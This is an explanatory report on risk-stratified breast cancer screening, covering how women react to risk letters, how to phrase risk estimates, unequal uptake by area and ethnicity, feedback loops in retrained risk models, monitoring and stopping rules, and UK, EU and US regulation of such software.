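Other studies found little lasting distress. *Psychological impact of risk-stratified screening as part of the NHS Breast Screening*, a BC-Predict questionnaire study of 662 women, found that those offered a risk estimate were no more anxious overall than those who had ordinary screening. For *What do women think about having received their breast cancer risk*, McWilliams, Ruane and colleagues interviewed 40 BC-Predict participants at different levels of risk. Low and average results reassured women, and surprising ones caused anxiety that soon passed. These women had received a clear mammogram result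 six to eight weeks before their risk letter, so a woman who gets a low score instead of a mammogram might feel less reassured.

Staff delivering BC-Predict were uneasy about helping women choose less frequent screening because they feared blame if a cancer appeared between appointments. A doctor with this fear might order an extra mammogram for a healthy woman with a low score, but still be too slow to investigate if she later finds a lump.

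### What people think of being screened less

Earlier surveys found that women accept extra screening for those at high risk more readily than less screening for those at low risk. The Danish researchers expected the same difficulty. The University of Cambridge reports strong public support for assessing the risk of all women aged 30 to 49, but this is weak evidence that women would accept less screening, because most women in that age group have no routine mammograms to lose.

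The low-risk women McWilliams and colleagues interviewed were mostly open to a longer gap between screenings, provided experts recommended it and could show it was safe. When the interviewers suggested intervals, five years was the most popular, though many women couldn't explain why, and most thought ten years was too long. Some liked the idea of freeing resources for women at higher risk, while others suspected the real purpose was to save money. When the interviewers asked what they would choose, several women who had been undecided preferred to keep going every three years.

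Many of the women didn't remember that screening can cause harm, and most regarded false alarms as a good way to rule out cancer. A woman who thinks mammograms can only help her will see having fewer of them as a loss. Women therefore need an explanation of overdiagnosis and unnecessary biopsies before they are offered fewer mammograms.

These studies can't show whether trust differs by ethnicity, because 19 of the 23 women were White British and only one was Indian and one Black African. This matters because South Asian women and women from poorer areas already attend breast screening less often in the UK. A letter advising fewer mammograms might confirm any suspicion that the health service gives them less, or lead them to think that attending was never important. To deserve their trust, the programme also has to check that its estimates are accurate for these groups.

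### Different ways to describe the same risk

If a 46-year-old woman has a five-year risk of 1% and the average for her age is 1.2%, a report can accurately describe her risk as 1% or as below average for her age.

| Format | What she reads | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A word | "Low risk" | She has to guess what it means |
| Risk over five years | 10 in 1,000 | She may forget the number |
| Risk over ten years | About 20 in 1,000 | It sounds twice as high |
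| Chance of staying free of cancer | 990 in 1,000 | She may overlook the other ten |
| Comparison with average | 17% below average | It hides how small the difference is |

Labels such as "low risk" are ambiguous on their own because programmes define them differently. A woman in her late forties with a five-year risk of 1.2% would be in WISDOM's lowest group, but her ten-year risk would be about 2.4%, which counts as average in BC-Predict. In WISDOM's risk-based arm, 71% of women in their forties were in the lowest group, so "low" was the normal result at that age.

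"Lower than average" is better than "low" because it prompts people to ask how much lower. BC-Predict's protocol uses "below average risk". The comparison should still appear with the absolute numbers, since "17% below average" could mean 10 in 1,000 compared with an average of 12, or 100 in 1,000 compared with an average of 120. If all the figures cover the same time period and are given as a number in 1,000, a woman can compare them without doing arithmetic.

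### Two letters to the same woman

Suppose the programme offers this woman mammograms from the age of 50. A poor letter might read:

> Good news! Your test shows you are at low risk of breast cancer. Your risk is 17% below average, so you do not need a mammogram. The enclosed leaflet has more information.

She could easily conclude that she has had a test for cancer and passed it. The letter gives no time period and no end to the period without mammograms, and it leaves any advice about symptoms to a leaflet she may never open. A better version would be:

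> Out of 1,000 women with answers like yours, we expect about 10 to get breast cancer in the next five years and about 990 not to. The average for your age is 12 in 1,000. Your risk is slightly lower than average, but you could still get breast cancer. This estimate cannot tell you whether you have cancer now. Whatever your risk, see your GP promptly if you notice a new lump, a change in the shape or skin of your breast, or discharge from a nipple, even if a doctor has checked something similar before. You will not be wasting anyone's time. We plan to invite you for a mammogram when you turn 50. At your level of risk, we think earlier mammograms would cause too many false alarms for the benefit they bring. Some doctors disagree and recommend starting at 40. Please call us if you would like to discuss this. Your risk can change, so we will ask you to update your answers in December 2028. Tell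 us sooner if a close relative gets breast or ovarian cancer.

The advice on symptoms comes early because a warning in the small print may not be enough. One man in Barnett's study recalled that his result letter had clearly advised seeing a doctor about symptoms, but the negative result had still comforted him. Another thought he had forgotten the information after almost two years. The programme should repeat the advice between appointments, perhaps by text message. The sentence about wasting time is for people who avoid seeing a doctor because one once dismissed them.

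The third paragraph gives a medical reason for the later start, because some women will otherwise assume the reason is money. It also mentions that doctors disagree. Women in WISDOM received conflicting advice from other sources, and a woman who first hears of the disagreement from her own doctor may stop trusting the programme.

Giving people a date for reassessment makes clear that their low-risk result is temporary. Several of the women McWilliams and colleagues interviewed wondered whether their risk would change with age. In *How do women experience a change in their clinically-derived breast cancer risk* (2026), women whose estimates had risen accepted the news, and those who had previously been discharged didn't blame the clinic. They were mainly pleased to qualify for yearly screening. A woman who developed cancer before her reassessment might be more likely to blame the clinic.

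The better letter is about five times as long as the poor one, and some women will read only the first few lines. Before sending the better letter, a programme should show both versions to women with different levels of education and fluency in English, and ask them whether they could still get breast cancer and what they would do about a lump. It should ask them again a year or more later, when most of them will have forgotten the numbers.

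## Running the programme and finding its errors

Some errors appear only after a programme has started and thousands of people have acted on their scores. A scoring error may delay one person's diagnosis and, if repeated across a region, can change how far cancers have spread when doctors find them, how long people wait for a clinic, and which groups benefit.

### When individual errors add up

Suppose a model gives 1,000 women a five-year risk of 1% when their true risk is 3%. About 30 of them will develop cancer instead of the predicted ten. If mammograms would have found 20 of the 30 cancers before symptoms appeared, doctors will now find those 20 later, and some will have spread. The 20 women will go to different hospitals over five years, so no single doctor is likely to notice a pattern.

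Scores that are too high do harm by filling clinics with women who don't need an appointment. Suppose a clinic can see 500 women a year, and the model refers 500 women at high risk and 1,000 others each year. If the clinic sees everyone in order of referral, the waiting list grows by 1,000 a year. After two years, a newly referred woman at high risk would wait four years.

A programme can also lose people's trust. BC-Predict's protocol, *What are the benefits and harms of risk stratified screening*, raised the possibility that just offering a risk assessment would put women off having a mammogram. Evans, McWilliams and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the effects of risk-stratified breast cancer screening*, found no sign of this in BC-Predict's main results, but the pandemic disrupted their comparison with ordinary screening.

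### Unequal access in England

For *The breast cancer risk assessment pathway in England*, Valasaki, Taylor and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 health professionals and policymakers about risk assessment for women under 50. The process usually starts when a woman tells her GP that she is worried about her family history. Interviewees thought that this favoured wealthier, better-educated women who speak English, and that access often depended more on ethnicity, place and income than on medical need. A nurse said that when sisters live in different areas, one might start mammograms at 34 while the other could get none locally until 40.

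The Cambridge team found most of its 29 interviewees through its own contacts. Twelve worked in the East of England, and no patients took part. The study therefore shows how professionals see the service but doesn't measure who gets access to it. It cites an estimate that fewer than 10% of women under 50 at moderate or high risk know about their risk. A programme that offered every woman an assessment could reach many of those who don't know, but only if they took part.

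### Who takes up the offer

BC-Predict invited women in north-west England who were due for a routine mammogram to complete an online risk questionnaire. The table lists its sites from most to least deprived, using each area's rank among English councils.

| Site | Deprivation rank (1 is most deprived) | Share of women invited for screening who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Withington | 2 | 6.6% |
| East Lancashire | 11 | 5.9% |
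| Oldham | 29 | 6.6% |
| Stockport | 130 | 13.8% |
| Trafford | 209 | 11.9% |
| Macclesfield | 228 | 14.5% |

The three most deprived sites together recruited 6.4% of women for risk assessment, and the other three recruited 13.4%. In relative terms, this gap was much wider than the existing gap in mammogram attendance, which was 53% to 55% at the most deprived sites and 63% to 64% at the others.

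After the assessment, only 80 of the 197 women at high risk (41%) took up an appointment to discuss their risk. *Psychological impact of providing women with personalised 10-year breast cancer risk estimates* reports that 3.2% of women in PROCAS, an earlier Manchester study, were at high risk. If that share and the 41% applied everywhere, 10,000 women in a deprived area would include 320 at high risk, of whom about 8 would reach an appointment, compared with about 17 in a better-off area. An audit of the model's accuracy among women who joined would not show the dropout or the difference between areas.

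Money also mattered after the appointment. Of the 107 women who chose extra mammograms, 50 had them privately, often because they were over 60 and the NHS did not offer them yearly screening.

The low uptake probably doesn't mean that women in poorer areas reject risk assessment. At Withington, 9% of women attending screening joined without being approached in person, compared with 63% (79 of 125) when a member of staff approached them at the clinic and offered a paper form. Evans and colleagues did not randomise this comparison, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Staff also heard that some women were suspicious of giving personal information online.

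Women recruited in person were also less likely to be at moderate or high risk (16%, compared with 23% of all participants). The online invitation seems to have attracted women who already had a reason to worry, such as a mother or sister with breast cancer. A clinic that planned its capacity from online volunteers would overestimate how many women a universal programme would refer.

Uptake by ethnicity is harder to measure. *Breast cancer risk in a screening cohort* compared PROCAS participants with census figures for Greater Manchester. Among women aged 46 to 49, Asian women made up 8.5% of the local population but only 2.7% of participants. That is about a third of the share expected if uptake were equal, and at ages 55 to 59 it was about a quarter. Lower screening attendance among Asian women may explain part of the gap. BC-Predict could not calculate uptake by ethnicity because screening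 invitations don't record ethnicity.

### How retraining can make an error grow

A model's errors can also find their way into its future training data:

1. The model ranks a group too low, so the programme screens fewer of its members.
2. Doctors find some of the group's cancers later, after the study period has ended, or never.
3. The records for that period therefore contain fewer of the group's cancers.
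4. Developers retrain the model on those records, and it ranks the group lower still.

In the invented example below, a group of 10,000 people has 200 cancers over five years, a true risk of 2%. The records capture 95% of cancers in people the programme screens but only 70% in people it doesn't. At launch, the model's average estimate for the group is 1.8%, and 60% of the group are above the threshold. Each fall of 0.1 percentage points in the average estimate moves another 10% of the group below the threshold.

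| | Average estimate | Share screened | Cancers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1.80% | 60% | 170 |
| First retraining | 1.70% | 50% | 165 |
| Second retraining | 1.65% | 45% | 163 |
| Third retraining | 1.63% | 43% | 161 |
| Eventually | 1.60% | 40% | 160 |

Each fall is half the previous one, so the estimate settles at 1.6%, and a third fewer people have screening than at launch. By then the model predicts 160 cancers, the same number the records contain, so a calibration check shows nothing wrong.

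The outcome depends heavily on how many people are close to the threshold. If each fall of 0.1 points moved 20% of the group below the threshold, the falls would not get smaller, and after three retrainings nobody in the group would have screening. The gap in recording is deliberately large, as in the earlier example of Groups A and B.

The same loop can push high scores higher. People with high scores have more scans, which find more harmless cancers, and the retrained model then gives these people even higher scores. Prevention can lower scores. Bowel screening, for example, removes growths before they turn into cancer, so a retrained model may underestimate the risk of people who had them.

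*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines this second problem in a risk tool for deciding which cases to investigate. People whose cases are investigated may get help, so their outcomes no longer reflect their original risk. One solution in the paper is to train the model only on cases that were not investigated. In cancer screening, that would discard most of the data on people at high risk. It would be better to record each person's screening and preventive treatment and allow for them in the analysis.

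### Breaking the loop

The most direct remedy is to screen a random sample of the low-risk group. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers models that advise doctors against ordering a laboratory test. If a doctor follows the advice, nobody learns what the test would have shown. Doctors may ignore the advice for reasons missing from the records, so estimating how often they do so may not correct for the missing results. The paper proposes choosing which patients to test using only the model's output and a random number generator. Analysts then know how likely each patient was to have the test and can weight the results accordingly.

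Suppose a programme screens a random 1,000 of its 10,000 low-risk people and finds eight cancers over five years. That suggests about 80 in the whole group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35 to 158, so a sample this small can reveal only a large error. The programme could learn more from the same number of scans by sampling mainly people just below the threshold, for whom a modest error changes what they are offered. Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, so analysts should compare stage as well as numbers. People in the sample also face false alarms, and should be told why they were invited and that they can refuse.

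Cancer registries are a cheaper source of outcome data. They include cancers that other hospitals find through symptoms years after a person's last contact with the programme, but not cancers that are never diagnosed.

Developers can also wait longer before retraining. If longer follow-up in the example raised the share of cancers captured in unscreened people from 70% to 90%, the group's average estimate would rise to about 1.87% and 67% would qualify for screening, which would partly correct the error. But an old model may become inaccurate for other reasons, such as a fall in smoking. Analysts can correct some of this inaccuracy by adjusting the model to current cancer rates without relearning who is at risk. They should also keep the data from before launch as a fixed comparison, because the programme's decisions have not affected it.

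### How slowly harm appears

If low-risk people normally have 20 advanced cancers per 100,000 person-years, 10,000 of them followed for two years would have four on average. Eight or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so eight is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. But if the programme had doubled the rate, there would be eight or more only about 55% of the time, so the alarm would miss the doubling about 45% of the time.

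| Low-risk people followed for two years | Advanced cancers expected | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a 50% rise | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 8 | 5% | 26% | 55% |
| 25,000 | 10 | 16 | 5% | 43% | 84% |
| 50,000 | 20 | 28 | 5% | 67% | 98% |

Even the largest programme in the table would provide little information about a small ethnic group. A group making up 5% of the 50,000 would have one expected case. If the expected number doubled to two, an alarm set at four cases would go off only 14% of the time.

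These figures are optimistic, because a cancer that screening would have found this year may take several years to become advanced. The programme can therefore look safe for its first two years even if it is doing harm. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. Ten independent yearly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

A programme can detect an error in its risk estimates sooner by counting all cancers than by waiting for advanced ones, which are fewer. At the rate in WISDOM's lowest-risk group, 10,000 women would have about 34 invasive breast cancers in two years. An alarm set at 45 cancers would go off about 4% of the time if the predicted rate were correct and about 82% of the time if the true rate were 50% higher. Delayed diagnosis can hide some of the excess, however.

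### What to monitor

| What to track | Warning sign | When it becomes informative |
|---|---|---|
| Completed assessments and missing answers | One area, language or ethnic group falls behind | Weeks |
| Share of people ranked low | A sudden change after new software or a reworded question | Weeks |
| Appointments and waiting times for high-risk people | Long waits, or many people who never attend | Months |
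| Reassessments carried out on time | People stay in the low-risk group after their review date | From the first review date |
| Predicted and recorded cancers | More cancers than predicted among people ranked low | Two years or more |
| Cancers found between screens or before the next planned invitation | A rise among people screened less | Several years |
| Stage at diagnosis | A growing share of advanced cancers | Several years |

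Analysts should report the measures for each risk group and each population group, using the fairness measures the programme chose before launch. People with no scheduled mammograms can't have an interval cancer in the usual sense, so for them the table includes any cancer that appears before their next planned invitation.

The system should return low-risk people to the standard offer if their reassessment date passes without a new estimate. People with missing data should also get the standard offer. About 91% of the women invited for screening at BC-Predict's sites never joined, so in a similar programme most women's screening would depend on the default for missing data. If the software treated an unanswered questionnaire as low risk, those women would lose mammograms.

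### When to stop

A programme should write its stopping rules before launch, when nobody has results to defend. It could set two thresholds for advanced cancers in the low-risk group. If four were expected, the programme would investigate at seven or more. Chance alone would produce that many 11% of the time, and a doubled rate would do so 69% of the time. At ten or more, the programme would immediately return the whole group to standard screening. Chance alone would produce that many less than 1% of the time, but a doubled rate would do so only 28% of the time. The programme should also restore screening for any group with an unexplained excess of all cancers while analysts look for the cause.

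An independent committee with access to results by group would be well placed to make the decision, which shouldn't belong to the model's developer or to the managers whose budget depends on fewer scans.

### Who calls people back

A programme that tells a 42-year-old woman to wait until 50 has to be able to find her eight years later, even if she has moved house and changed doctors. If analysts discover a faulty score, the programme also has to identify everyone who received one. Both tasks require a register of each person's answers, model version, score, offer and review date, and one named body responsible for acting on it.

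England's national breast screening programme oversees women at ordinary risk and at very high risk, but local services manage those at moderate or high risk. One radiologist told Valasaki and colleagues that this division "makes no sense". The researchers recommend bringing women at moderate or high risk into the national programme, with a register to invite them back and record their outcomes. England has recently made similar changes for people with Lynch syndrome.

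The government has promised a National Inherited Cancer Predisposition Registry, which Breast Cancer Now's *The UK government's cancer plan* welcomes as a start. The registry is meant for people at increased risk, so it would not by itself solve the problem of recalling people at low risk.

### Approval in the UK

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates risk software that counts as a medical device, but its approval doesn't put the software into a national screening programme. Ministers in the four UK nations decide that, advised by the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), whose remit includes risk-stratified screening.

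The committee reviews any major change to a programme, including a new test that uses AI. It considers staffing, overdiagnosis and whether a test works less well in a particular demographic group, according to UK NSC's *Evidence generation when your digital technology is relevant to a national screening*. A new test must first meet the device rules, and UK NSC (2026) also asks for peer-reviewed evidence about the whole screening pathway, not just the test's accuracy. Randomised trials are still expected where feasible. If a proposal looks promising but needs data from routine care, the committee can ask ministers to approve an in-service evaluation, in which the NHS introduces the change while researchers collect results.

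The committee now takes new proposals every two years, and the latest window closed on 30 September 2026. If MyPeBS reports between windows, its results could be considered under an exceptions process for significant new evidence.

Rules for AI devices already in use may become stricter. In September 2026 a national commission recommended that new AI models start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation based on real-world results (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). It also recommended continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers. The government has not yet formally responded. Continuous monitoring would suit screening models well, provided regulators allow for the years that advanced cancers take to appear.

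### Approval in the EU

Each EU country decides which screening to offer, but the software must meet EU law. Most AI medical software needs an independent assessment under the medical device regulations. Software that needs this assessment also counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act, which adds duties on data quality, human oversight and monitoring after sale.

The EU has postponed those duties. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* sets out the two new dates:

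- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, a category that includes some tools public authorities use to decide who is eligible for services such as healthcare.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

The date for a cancer risk model that counts as a high-risk medical device is therefore 2 August 2028. The device regulations already apply.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) also helps with audits. Developers of high-risk AI already had a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends it to organisations that use high-risk AI. They may process this data only where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards.

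The 2028 date may still change. A separate European Commission proposal would make the device regulations the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. In September, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies warned that this could take medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). The European Parliament was due to vote on the device reforms in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

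### Approval in the United States

The FDA decides whether companies can market risk software that counts as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images, such as Allix5, generally needs FDA authorisation, but a 2016 law exempts some tools that help doctors make decisions using other data. A simple questionnaire-based calculator may therefore reach patients without FDA review. The FDA can also approve a plan for future updates, which lets a developer retrain a model within agreed limits without applying again. For a screening model, the plan should state how long follow-up must last before retraining.

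In the United States, who should have screening depends mainly on the USPSTF's recommendations and insurers' coverage rules, not on the FDA. The federal rule on discrimination also applies to hospitals' use of a model. No national programme invites everyone to cancer screening, so a health system that adopts a risk model has to take responsibility for recalling patients, including those who later change insurer.
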